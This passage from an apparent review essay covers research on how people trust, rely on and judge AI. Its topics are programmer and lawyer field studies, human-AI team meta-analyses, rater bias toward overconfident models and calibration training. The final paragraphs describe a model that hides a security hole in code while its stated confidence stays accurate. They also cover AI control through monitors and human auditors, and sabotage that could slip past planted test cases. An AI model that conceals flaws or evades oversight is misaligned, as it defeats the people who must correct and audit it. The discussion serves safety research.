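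The result also doesn't mean that the juniors stopped learning, since those in both groups may have improved by the same amount. The lawyers did the redlining only once, so the researchers compared people who had used AI with people who had not, and couldn't compare each lawyer's work with their own earlier work. The preregistration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), included redlining in both rounds, which would have given a starting point, and a blind comparison of the lawyers' real patent drafts.

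About a third of the lawyers in each group dropped out before the redlining task. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of lawyers may still have left each group. Lichtenberg reports that Google built the assistant, ran the study, paid its direct costs and employs six of the seven authors.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Field experiments can also compare how much people think AI helps them with how much it actually does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran such an experiment in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

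The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

| Effect of AI on the time a job took | |
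|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers believed afterwards that a job taking 100 minutes without AI would have taken 80 minutes with it, but the measured average was 119 minutes. They were wrong about whether AI had saved time even though they had done the work themselves on code they knew well. People who overestimate their scores in laboratory tests also misjudge how much AI has helped them, though their mistake is about performance rather than time.

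The slowdown estimate is now out of date because it was measured with AI tools from early 2025. It was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the researchers warned that it might not hold for other kinds of work.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, this time with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI now reduced the time per job by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

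METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take AI two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

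Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If the programmer keeps three of the five suitable jobs out of the experiment, AI saves only 10 of the remaining 70 hours, or 14%. Random assignment can't correct this underestimate, because the jobs are missing before it begins.

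Timing the work had also become harder. Programmers often started an AI agent on one job and did something else while it ran, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each job. METR concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only weak evidence of how much.

One way round the problem is to give everyone some form of AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older model Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, nobody has to give up AI, and nobody can hold back the jobs best suited to it. But it measures how much more one model helps than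 another, not how much AI helps overall, and the result may depend heavily on the task chosen.

### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys can cover many occupations and collect people's reports of thoughts that their on-screen activity doesn't show. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about times they had used AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

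This fits the experiments in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But the survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may be confident in AI mainly on routine tasks, such as tidying a list, that need little thought anyway. Someone who has checked an AI's work many times and found it sound also has good reason to be confident and to check less. The researchers would have needed to know how often the AI was right in order to distinguish this person from someone who had stopped paying attention.

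The answers also depend on how well people notice their own thinking. An experienced editor may correct an AI's draft so automatically that it doesn't feel like critical thinking, while a beginner may struggle with the same draft, report a lot of thinking and miss the mistakes. A person's general attitude to AI could affect both answers, making the link between them look stronger than it is.

Self-reports are more reliable for some questions than for others. Becker and colleagues relied on programmers' own reports of how long each job had taken, backed up by screen recordings. People can fairly easily note how long a job took just after finishing it, but to estimate AI's effect they must also imagine how long the job would have taken without it, and that is where the programmers went wrong. People can also give reasons for their choices that would not appear in any log. METR learned from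 surveys and interviews, not from its timing data, that programmers were keeping their most suitable jobs out of the experiment.

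## Pooled results and the limits of the methods

The result of a single experiment or survey may reflect an odd task or an unusual sample. A meta-analysis reduces this risk by averaging many studies. Because the studies use different scales, researchers convert each result to Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is considered a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

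### Equal trust, worse treatment

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with either a human or a machine. The review included only studies in which the human and machine partners had the same role and performed equally well, though their voice and appearance could differ. It pooled 468 results from 146 of the studies. In the table, a negative number means that people showed less of the response with a machine.

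| Response | Gap (g) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust, as people acted on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |

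Prosocial behaviour includes sharing money in a dictator game, and moral engagement includes feeling guilty. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.65 standard deviations puts the average person facing a machine at about the 26th percentile of people facing a human. "Trust, as people acted on it" covers reliance and other risks that people took on their partner. The data were about 13 times as likely if this trust was the same for humans and machines as if it differed. For reported trust the ratio was less than 3, which is only weak evidence of no difference, so people may trust machines slightly less.

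People can trust a machine as much as a person and still treat it worse, because trust depends on what they expect from a partner, while generosity depends on what they think they owe it. In the Trust game, Americans took a chance on an AI about as often as on a human but returned an AI's cooperation far less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value machines as much as humans for reaching a goal, but less for their own sake.

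Equal trust is also less surprising when the partners perform equally well, since people have the same reasons to rely on both. We can't infer from this result how much people trust a machine that is much better or worse than a human.

The pooled gap for strategic choices is small compared with the machine penalty in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma. That penalty was 13 percentage points, or about 0.26 standard deviations, which lies outside the pooled interval. One reason may be that the category averages choices like player one's with choices like player two's, which would hide most of the penalty. The American results may also have been unusually large.

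Research on customers has found a similar pattern. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) cites two meta-analyses in which customers reacted more negatively to automated agents than to human ones, though the difference was smaller than researchers had assumed. Aalborg University describes a meta-analysis of 327 such studies with almost 282,000 participants.

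### Whether a human and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity.

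The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). The average for creative tasks, such as writing a text, was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could have been zero. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

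It mattered more which of the two was stronger. When the human was better alone, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it (−0.54). One experiment found both patterns:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That may be true, but part of the contrast comes from comparing each team with whichever of the human or the AI was more accurate alone. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 points on the birds. The review team still counts as a failure because it didn't beat the AI's 73%, whereas the bird team was compared with the human's 81%.

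These experiments mostly used older systems that classify or predict. Recchia and colleagues point out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That could mean newer systems are easier to work with, but an update suggests that the loss persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, selected them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the first set. People with an AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments.

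The update did not clearly reproduce the most hopeful result of 2024. Combinations beat humans alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the human was stronger. Complementarity requires beating the stronger of the two, which in the second case is the human, so there is no clear complementarity there either. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031), but this finding is tentative because the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests.

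People can know things the AI doesn't even when the average result is negative. According to Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining human and AI diagnoses on more than 2,100 case descriptions gave better results than either group alone, because they made different mistakes. But people in the pooled experiments often lacked a good way to decide when to overrule the AI.

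### Simulated advisers and planned mistakes

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used a simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, but their choice affects how much people rely on it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 Americans watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the AI succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If people expected the same success rates to continue, the tool was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. Bids fell as the errors increased, but by much less than the tool's value did.

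When an experiment fixes how often the adviser is wrong, it is risky to generalise from any single figure for how often people follow wrong advice. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups with equally accurate advisers are safer to generalise from. In one such comparison, people did better when confidence ratings were more informative.

The error rate also decides whether working with an AI looks like a success. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot scored 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, while people without one scored 46%. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the questions, and people use it in the same way whatever p is, then

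accuracy with the chatbot = 71p + 32(1 − p)

If the chatbot's accuracy, p, is 0.5, this gives a combined accuracy of about 51%, slightly better than either the people or the chatbot alone. If p is 0.9, combined accuracy is 67%, which is 23 points worse than the chatbot alone. A meta-analysis would count the first case as complementarity and the second as a large loss, even though people are no worse at judging advice in the second.

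The results so far concern advice that people can only take or leave. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) compared such advice with conversation. In older data from 1,621 people who got an AI's answer with an explanation, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But when 667 other people could talk with a language model, their accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama scored 39% alone and the participants scored 55.5% alone. They improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. The tasks and participants also differed between the two datasets, so conversation may not be the only cause. Even so, results from one-way advice may not apply to chatbots.

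Some researchers go further and choose tasks on which the AI will fail, as with the film questions. This design can show that people adopt answers they can't check, but not how often this does harm. In the trivia matches of *AI, Take the Wheel*, where nobody had arranged for the AIs to fail, an AI rarely persuaded expert players to give up a right answer. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the players gave up a right one more than 10% of the time.

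Following an AI's planned mistake also doesn't prove that a person is irrational. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a decision is flawed only if the person had enough information to make a better one. Taking an umbrella on a day that stays dry is no mistake if the forecast gave a high chance of rain. The researchers found 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to show flawed judgement, and only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim. The drops in accuracy measured in the other 29 are still valid, but it may be unfair to call them a bias.

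### Short sessions and few countries

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on which answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the average was positive (0.30), but it came from only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

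Short sessions are therefore weak evidence about experienced users. In the dot-colour experiment, people learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, and Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved so much with practice that help which had seemed useful was no longer useful. The results are still a fair guide to first encounters, and they may also apply to experienced users who never find out whether the advice was right.

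Single games between strangers can show what people think they owe a machine, but these results, too, may not hold over longer interactions. When players met repeatedly and could exchange messages, the machine penalty (lower cooperation with machines than with humans) sometimes disappeared.

Most participants in Zhou and colleagues' studies came from rich Western countries, and most of the rest from East Asia. Japanese players exploited an AI less than American players did, so a percentage from one country can't be generalized to people everywhere. Students in three Chinese cities cooperated less with selfish or unconditionally cooperative machines than with humans, so lower cooperation with machines is not purely American. Experience with AI may matter as much as nationality. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from people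 used to AI may not apply to those who are not.

### Partners weaker than current models

Published research tends to describe older AI models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing. The lag was only a third as large among papers that stated when they ran their tests, so missing dates may have inflated the estimate. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average time between the release of the newest model a medical paper named and the paper's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 in mid-2026.

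Few of those papers are about cooperation, but experiments with human participants take at least as long to publish. None of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled used generative AI. Even the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out much of the work on the latest models.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating what a study measured at the time from what it implies now. Conclusions about whether people can still improve on an AI's answers age fastest, because they depend directly on its accuracy. So do estimates of the time it saves. A finding that people take confident wording as a sign of accuracy should last longer because it is mainly about readers, though they may also change as they get used to chatbots.

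Karpus and colleagues' games in effect tested reactions to the word "AI", so a more capable model would have made no difference. But Americans probably understood that word differently in 2019 than they do now. Repeating the Trust game with the same instructions would show whether the penalty has changed.

### Exploiting machines and deferring to them

People take advantage of machines in games but follow their suggestions in advice trials, so the two sets of results seem to contradict each other.

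| Kind of evidence | What people did | Likely benefit to them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, United States | Returned an AI's cooperation 34% of the time and a human's 75% | 60 cents for defecting |
| Puzzles with a chatbot | Followed 73% of the wrong answers they consulted | Less work |
| Conversation records | Continued after 71% of answers without visibly questioning them | Less time |
| Patent lawyers, after three months | Wrote drafts 0.38 standard deviations better with an AI | Better work |

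American players expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, which suggests that they did not exploit it because they thought little of it. Someone who sees a machine as a capable tool has no reason to share money with it but good reason to use its answers, so exploiting an AI and relying on its advice need not be contradictory. Either choice can also be the easier or more profitable one. To test whether contempt for machines explains the exploitation, researchers could have the same people play against an AI and then decide whether to take its advice. If it does, those who exploited the AI most should also reject its advice most often.

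Field experiments that report gains can be consistent with the pooled losses because the researchers compared different things. The patent lawyers did better than lawyers without the assistant, which agrees with the pooled gain over humans alone. Nobody graded patents that the AI had drafted by itself, so the lawyers could have improved and still done worse than the AI. The programmers who worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 tools are an exception to that average gain. They knew their projects well and were probably better at those jobs than the tools, and the update found no broad gain when people were better than the AI.

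Results on cooperation differ even among the games. Yasseri and colleagues conclude from the literature that AI's effect on cooperation depends on the setting and has no consistent direction. For example, labeling a player as a machine lowered cooperation in many two-player games but made no detectable difference in groups with several humans and one bot.

Field studies don't yet show whether people exploit machines in daily life, because the lawyers and programmers had no way to profit at a machine's expense, and chatbot users seldom have one. Better evidence could come from places where people compete with machines, such as road junctions with driverless taxis or online markets where software bargains with customers.

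## How alignment research uses these findings

Alignment researchers use experiments on trust and reliance to look for biases that raters could pass on to a model, to improve how they collect judgements, and to train models to express doubt more accurately.

### Judges who know less than the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds outside research through its Alignment Project. One of the project's research areas, *Cognitive Science*, deals with mistakes people consistently make when they supervise AI.

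AISI wants to know how to train a model to produce good work using judgements from raters who can't always recognise it. In the problem it describes, the model produces text, code or actions whose quality someone could in principle establish, though perhaps not just by looking at them. The raters know less about the task than the model does. They say which outputs they prefer and sometimes how sure they are, and weaker AI systems may help them.

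AISI asks whether a rater's confident judgements should count for more. Suppose three raters compare answers A and B. One is 90% sure that A is better, and the other two are each 60% sure of B. A majority vote picks B. But if all three are calibrated and make independent mistakes, the first rater's judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 for A and the other two together give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for B, so A is ahead by 4 to 1. If the first rater is right only 65% of the time when claiming 90%, B is slightly ahead. AISI therefore also asks about giving less weight to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. Weighting may not help much when raters have used an AI, since Fernandes and colleagues found that the confidence of people working with ChatGPT only weakly separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

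AISI also asks whether it helps to pool many raters' judgements, using methods like those of Bahrami and colleagues, or to let raters talk before they decide. Pooling removes random mistakes but can make shared ones worse. If a persuasive answer misleads 60% of raters, a single rater picks the better answer 40% of the time, but a majority of 11 picks it only about 25% of the time.

Other questions are how long raters should spend on each judgement, since slower raters produce less training data, and what they should ask the model when they doubt its answer. AISI also wants to test supervision methods by having people play the AI's part where current models can't yet. Earlier trials of this kind found that human debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Theorists have since proposed a form of debate meant to avoid the problem of hidden flaws,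 and AISI lists testing it with human participants as future work.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, proposed a half-day workshop for 2026 to bring more cognitive scientists into alignment research. Two of the five organisers are at AISI. The workshop would cover four questions: what AI should be aligned to when people's values vary and change, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how dealing with AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. On human feedback, the organisers point out that psychologists have long known that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, but researchers have rarely applied such findings to people judging long written answers. The plan included six talks, a panel and group discussions about which experiments to run next.

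### From confident wording to overconfident models

Raters could teach a model to sound too sure. Suppose a model gets half of 100 questions right, and raters compare a plain version of each answer with a hedged one. They can check 20 of the answers, and on those they choose the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged one when it is wrong, so each version wins 10 times. On the 80 they can't check, they choose the plain version 70% of the time because it sounds more competent. The plain version wins 56 of these and 66 of the 100 overall, although only 50 of the answers are right.

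Developers commonly use such choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer raters will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the reward model would learn to give unhedged answers higher scores, and the language model would learn to stop hedging, even on the 50 questions it gets wrong. It would still be right half the time, so a test that measured only accuracy would not detect the change.

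Training can also exaggerate the raters' preference. In a standard version of the method, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, then

final odds of plain wording = starting odds × (66/34)^(1/β)

If the model hedged half its answers at the start and β is 0.2, training it on the preferences of raters who chose plain wording two times out of three would produce a model that hedges about one answer in 29.

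Evidence supports several steps in this argument. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores. They also scored plain statements above emphatic ones, so raters may dislike doubt more than they like displays of certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work in which reward models favoured high confidence whether or not the answer was correct, and so trained language models to be overconfident. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the same argument about raters on conceptual grounds, without new data.

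The effect may not apply to every kind of cue. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also reports a 2023 finding that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of models' internal probabilities but improved the calibration of the percentages they stated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated percentages to a small set of model components that did not respond to whether the answer was correct. All the models in that study had already gone through further training, so it can't show whether human feedback caused the problem. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would help settle this.

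Besides raters, another possible cause is training on questions with checkable answers. Developers often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) cites theoretical work on how this kind of scoring can produce confident wrong answers.

A different reward can remove the incentive to bluff. The developer asks the model to state its confidence, q, and subtracts a penalty equal to the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

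p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability of being right, p. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.5 points if the model states 100% confidence and 0.25 if it states 50%. The developer must also reward correct answers, because otherwise a model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows which combinations of rewards prevent such strategies.

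### Training a model to report its doubt

Recent models still have trouble stating confidence that matches their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Confidence differed so much between models that it mainly indicated which model had answered. These results come from one narrow task.

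Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state the confidence they have internally. As in Liu and Cohan's study of hedges, internal confidence means how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The method works in six steps:

1. The researchers teach the model to attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each sentence it writes.
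2. The model answers training questions and rates how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. For each of these questions, the model writes several answers. The researchers score them for accuracy, format and calibration, and above all for faithfulness, meaning how closely the stated scores match internal confidence.
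4. The model predicts what share of the sentences in each answer have a faithful score. If the prediction is P and the true share is F, the quality of this self-judgement is Z = 1 − (P − F)².
5. Training strengthens answers that score above the group's average and weakens those below it. When an answer is more faithful than average, the researchers multiply its faithfulness advantage by 1 + Z.
6. A second language model turns the numerical scores into hedges that suit the reader and the subject.

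Suppose two answers are equally faithful, with 75% of their sentences correctly scored, and both are 0.2 points above the average for faithfulness. The model predicts 95% for the first and 25% for the second. Z is 0.96 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so their advantages rise from 0.2 to 0.39 and 0.35. Training strengthens both answers, but the first slightly more because the model's prediction for it was closer to 75%.

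The researchers trained the models on one set of questions and tested them on ten. The table compares their method with the same training without step 5's multiplier. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows the mismatch between internal confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. GPT-5 and Gemini had special instructions on expressing uncertainty.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Mismatch |
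|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, full method | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Two small models became more faithful than much larger ones. The "up to 63%" improvement reported in the paper's abstract is Qwen's rise from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama scored only about 9% higher than it did when trained without the multiplier, and its internal confidence became a worse guide to accuracy, so a faithful report of that confidence is less useful to a reader.

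Self-judgement may also contribute less than the method's name implies. Z is close to 1 unless the prediction is far off, so the multiplier roughly doubles the reward for faithfulness in most above-average answers. A constant multiplier of 2 would be a stricter comparison, because it would separate the benefit of good self-judgement from the benefit of rewarding faithfulness more.

Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of an earlier method at least 95% of the time for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit with the context. These ratings don't measure whether the hedges help people decide when to accept an answer. To find out, researchers could show participants answers the model gave before and after training, as in the advice experiments, and count how many right and wrong answers participants accept.

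*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model that nearly always states similar confidence rarely produces other values during training, so a reward has little chance to reinforce them. Teaching the model beforehand to use a wider range improved both its calibration and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring overreliance before release

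Better hedges are useful only if they change what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance should become central to developing and releasing language models, because harms such as lost skills may take years to appear. They recommend measuring how much of an output people use, whether they achieve their goals, and related behaviour such as clicking on sources.

Under the proposed definition, people overrely when they rely on a model and don't get the outcome they wanted. This definition works for open-ended tasks with no answer key, but it treats bad luck as bad judgement. A patient who follows a model's sound advice and doesn't recover would have overrelied, even though Hullman and colleagues would see no mistake in the decision. Comparing large, randomly assigned groups would reduce this problem, since luck should affect both groups about equally.

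Before releasing a new model, a developer could use the experimental designs described earlier to test it, randomly assigning people to use either the current model or the new one on the same tasks. The developer would need to report both the overreliance rate, which is the share of the model's mistakes that people accept, and the total number of mistakes accepted. Suppose the current model makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers and people accept 5 of them, while the new one makes 4 and people accept 3. The overreliance rate rises from 50% to 75%, but people accept fewer mistakes in total. Whether the new model is safer also depends on how serious those 3 mistakes are.

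This example bears on the objection that overreliance will matter less as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Overreliance could still matter less even if they are right. Another objection is that there is little evidence of widespread overreliance, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. That is a good reason to develop better measures, but it doesn't show that overreliance is common.

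Developers can also look for problems after releasing a model. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that AI had undermined users' judgement, and reported that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. Conversation records cover far more situations than an experiment could, but developers can use them to find problems only after people have used the model.

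### Uncertainty and dependence in the developers' own documents

Two leading developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic published the current description for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. They count deliberately vague answers as dishonest and unnecessary caveats as unhelpful.

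Askell and Carlsmith accept any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who wants to become a better programmer needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith add that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

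OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

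Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns models against seeking immediate approval, which fails people where they most need help, and against the opposite fault of privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the choice remains theirs.

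These documents state aims that the models don't always meet, as Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to its constitution. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

What people would endorse on reflection also depends on what they know. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their scores with ChatGPT, and programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People with such beliefs might endorse a habit they would drop if they saw the results. A developer could check this by showing users their marked work and asking whether they still wanted to rely on the model in the same way.

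### How accommodating an AI should be

The economic games are most relevant to AI agents that deal with other people on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating the price of a used car. An agent that concedes too easily may serve its owner badly, since the students in China cooperated less with the unconditionally cooperative agent than with the fair one. But the fair agent sometimes broke its promises, which would conflict with the constitution's standards of honesty.

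Unlike the players in the games, a user has no money to gain by cheating their own assistant. The main danger of an assistant being too accommodating to its user is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which the games did not test. The advice experiments are more relevant. In the study by Srinivasan and Thomason, people with high trust in an AI made better decisions when they saw reasons why its answer might be wrong. This suggests that an assistant can help by arguing against its own answer when a user seems too ready to accept it.

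An AI could also accommodate people by reasoning as they do. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) argues for this in high-stakes decisions and reports a survey in which many users called human-like reasoning essential when an AI's reasons mattered to them. Such reasoning should be easier to follow and check. But the photograph experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that people gain most from a partner that makes different mistakes. An AI that reasoned like its users might share more of their mistakes, which could make it less useful as a second opinion.

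### Objections and replies

Cues that help people judge an answer can also be used to manipulate them. A developer who learns which hedges make people check an answer also learns which wording stops them from checking. One response is to choose a training target that doesn't reward persuasiveness, as in Liu and colleagues' method, which rewards a match between a model's stated and internal confidence.

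Developers can also test for manipulation by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept with and without a cue. An informative cue leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while a merely persuasive one leads them to accept more of both. This test requires knowing which answers are right, so for advice about a career or a marriage, developers have to rely more on rules about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to use evidence, sound arguments and accurate appeals to emotion, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Checking whether a model follows such a rule is harder than counting the wrong answers people accept.

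Another objection is that user studies go out of date quickly, so a result may describe a model that few people still use. Developers can respond by repeating the same test with new participants for each major release. One reason to do this is that the author-age study found large differences between models, so results for one model may be a poor guide to the next. Repetition costs money, but developers don't need to design a new experiment each time.

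Calibrated wording does not reveal a model's aims, which is its most serious limitation. A model might hide a security hole in a program and still be right when it says it is 95% sure the program will run. A good record on ordinary questions could even make people less watchful. Accurate statements of doubt help people catch honest mistakes, but people need other safeguards against hidden aims.

AISI describes some of these under the heading of AI control, which includes having other models monitor an AI, restricting what it can do, and asking people to investigate suspicious actions. It is hard for these human auditors to stay alert when nearly everything they see is harmless. They also may not know the code. AISI wants trials that compare ways of auditing and look for remedies. Researchers could, for example, plant more known bad cases among the harmless ones, but auditors might then become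 good at spotting planted cases and still miss a sabotage attempt that looks different.
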